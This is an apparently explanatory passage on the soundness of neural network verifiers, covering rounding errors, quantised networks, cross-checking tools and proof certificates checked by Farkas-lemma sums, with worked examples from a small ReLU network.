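Outward rounding is enough to cover the real-number network, but it may not cover the deployed one, whose rounding errors depend on the order of operations. With three significant digits and outward rounding, computing 100 + 0.4 − 100 from left to right gives the interval from 0 to 1. Subtracting first gives exactly 0.4, which misses the result of 0 that a deployed program could get by working from left to right. Szász and colleagues prove that outward-rounded intervals are practically sound if the deployed program always uses one known order and the verifier follows it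 with the same precision. If the order varies, the verifier has to find one that gives the extreme result, which they suspect is NP-hard.

A proof that uses outward rounding therefore applies only to particular software. A faster way of computing the same layer, or a chip with lower precision, may require a new analysis. Jia and Rinard recommend that developers of sound verifiers state which implementations their results cover.

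Exact solvers avoid rounding by computing with fractions, but they are likely to be slow on large networks. The calculations that turn the network into constraints would also have to be exact. Even then, the result would apply only to a network that runs in exact arithmetic, and Jia and Rinard knew of no deep learning library that supports this.

Another approach uses quantised networks to make the deployed calculation exact. Suppose every value in a layer is a multiple of 0.1 and every weight is a multiple of 0.5. Each weighted sum is then a multiple of 0.05. If the software's error is always less than 0.025, rounding the sum to the nearest multiple of 0.05 gives the exact result, regardless of the order of operations. The verifier can then analyse the same function that the deployed program computes.

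The drawback is that someone has to design and train the network in quantised form, and researchers have studied robust training less for quantised networks than for ordinary ones. Quantisation also does not make proofs easy. In the 2026 competition, no program proved any property of the traffic sign networks, whose weights are mostly limited to +1 and −1.

### Comparing tools and testing their bounds

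Running a second verifier can expose a false proof without changing the network. It takes about as much computation as the original proof and works best when the two programs share little code. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT would have agreed on false proofs for some average-pooling networks because both relied on the auto_LiRPA library. If the second verifier runs out of time, the original proof remains unconfirmed.

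A quicker test runs the network on inputs from the region and checks that each hidden unit's value falls within the verifier's bounds. In the example network at radius 0.2, h2 lies between 0 and 0.2. If a faulty verifier gave an upper bound of 0.1, running the network on (0.57, 0.43) would expose the error, since h2 is 0.14 there. The network labels this input correctly, so the test can reveal a bug without finding a counterexample.

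According to Ladner and colleagues, ACT includes this kind of check. The check can catch large errors, such as the average-pooling bug, but it may miss a bound that is wrong only in a small part of the region.

### Proof certificates

A more thorough approach is to have the verifier output a proof of its result, called a certificate. A separate program, called a proof checker, can then check it.

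The argument for certificates is that a checker can be much simpler than a verifier. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes mature verifiers as complex libraries that would be close to infeasible to verify directly. With certificates, only the checker has to be trustworthy. The verifier can use any shortcut to find the proof, because the check will fail if the proof contains a mistake.

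For a ReLU network, a certificate can list the cases and give a contradiction for each. Within a case, all the constraints are linear. By Farkas' lemma, if they have no solution, some weighted sum of them gives an impossible inequality such as 0 ≤ −1. The certificate therefore only has to supply the weights for each case.

To certify the example network at radius 0.17, the verifier assumes that an input in the square has a margin of zero or less. The square requires x1 to lie between 0.23 and 0.57 and x2 to be at least 0.43. Three cases cover every possibility:

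| Case | Constraints and weights | Their sum |
|---|---|---|
| h1 inactive | (x1 + x2 ≤ 0) + (−x1 ≤ −0.23) + (−x2 ≤ −0.43) | 0 ≤ −0.66 |
| h1 active, h2 inactive | (x1 + x2 ≤ 0.4) + (−x1 ≤ −0.23) + (−x2 ≤ −0.43) | 0 ≤ −0.26 |
| h1 and h2 active | (−3·x1 + 5·x2 ≤ 0.4) + 3·(x1 ≤ 0.57) + 5·(−x2 ≤ −0.43) | 0 ≤ −0.04 |

The checker confirms that the cases cover every possibility, that each constraint belongs to the problem, and that each sum is correct. It does not have to search for the weights used in the sums, and its checks do not depend on how the verifier found them.

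A checker can do these sums with exact fractions, which removes the verifier's rounding errors from the proof. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proposes certificates of this kind for contradictions and intermediate bounds. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that the time to check one certificate grows in proportion to the number of nonzero coefficients in the constraints and the length of the fractions.

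One contradiction is quick to check, but a full proof may need a very large number of them. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) remove facts that the verifier recorded but the final proof does not use. Their best method made proofs 37% to 82% smaller and cut checking time by 30% to 88%, but the verifier took 7% to 20% longer.

The checker also has to be reliable. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes that Marabou's proof checker is part of the verifier and uses floating-point arithmetic, so it may share some of the verifier's weaknesses. Researchers have built a formally verified checker for these proofs, but it does not support basic optimisations that verifiers use, which limits it to small networks.

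PICID, the verifier that combines Marabou with a SAT solver, writes its proofs in Alethe, a standard format for SMT solvers. An independent program called Carcara checks them. Nobody has formally verified Carcara, but it has far less code than PICID and computes with as many digits as it needs. Isac and colleagues report that more than 99% of PICID's proofs passed. PICID returned one unsound result in their tests, and its proof showed which steps could have caused the error.

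Before the proof begins, Marabou simplifies the network and property into a set of constraints. PICID's certificates do not cover this step, so an error in it could produce a valid proof of the wrong statement. PICID also supports only ReLU units so far. Certificates of this kind describe the network in exact real-number arithmetic, so they do not prove that the property holds for the deployed network, which uses finite-precision arithmetic.

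Only a few verifiers produce certificates. The 2026 competition did not require them, although Ladner and colleagues name requiring them as a longer-term goal. Newer methods that give probabilistic guarantees will need more complex certificates, because their checkers would have to handle formal proofs in probability theory as well as weighted sums.
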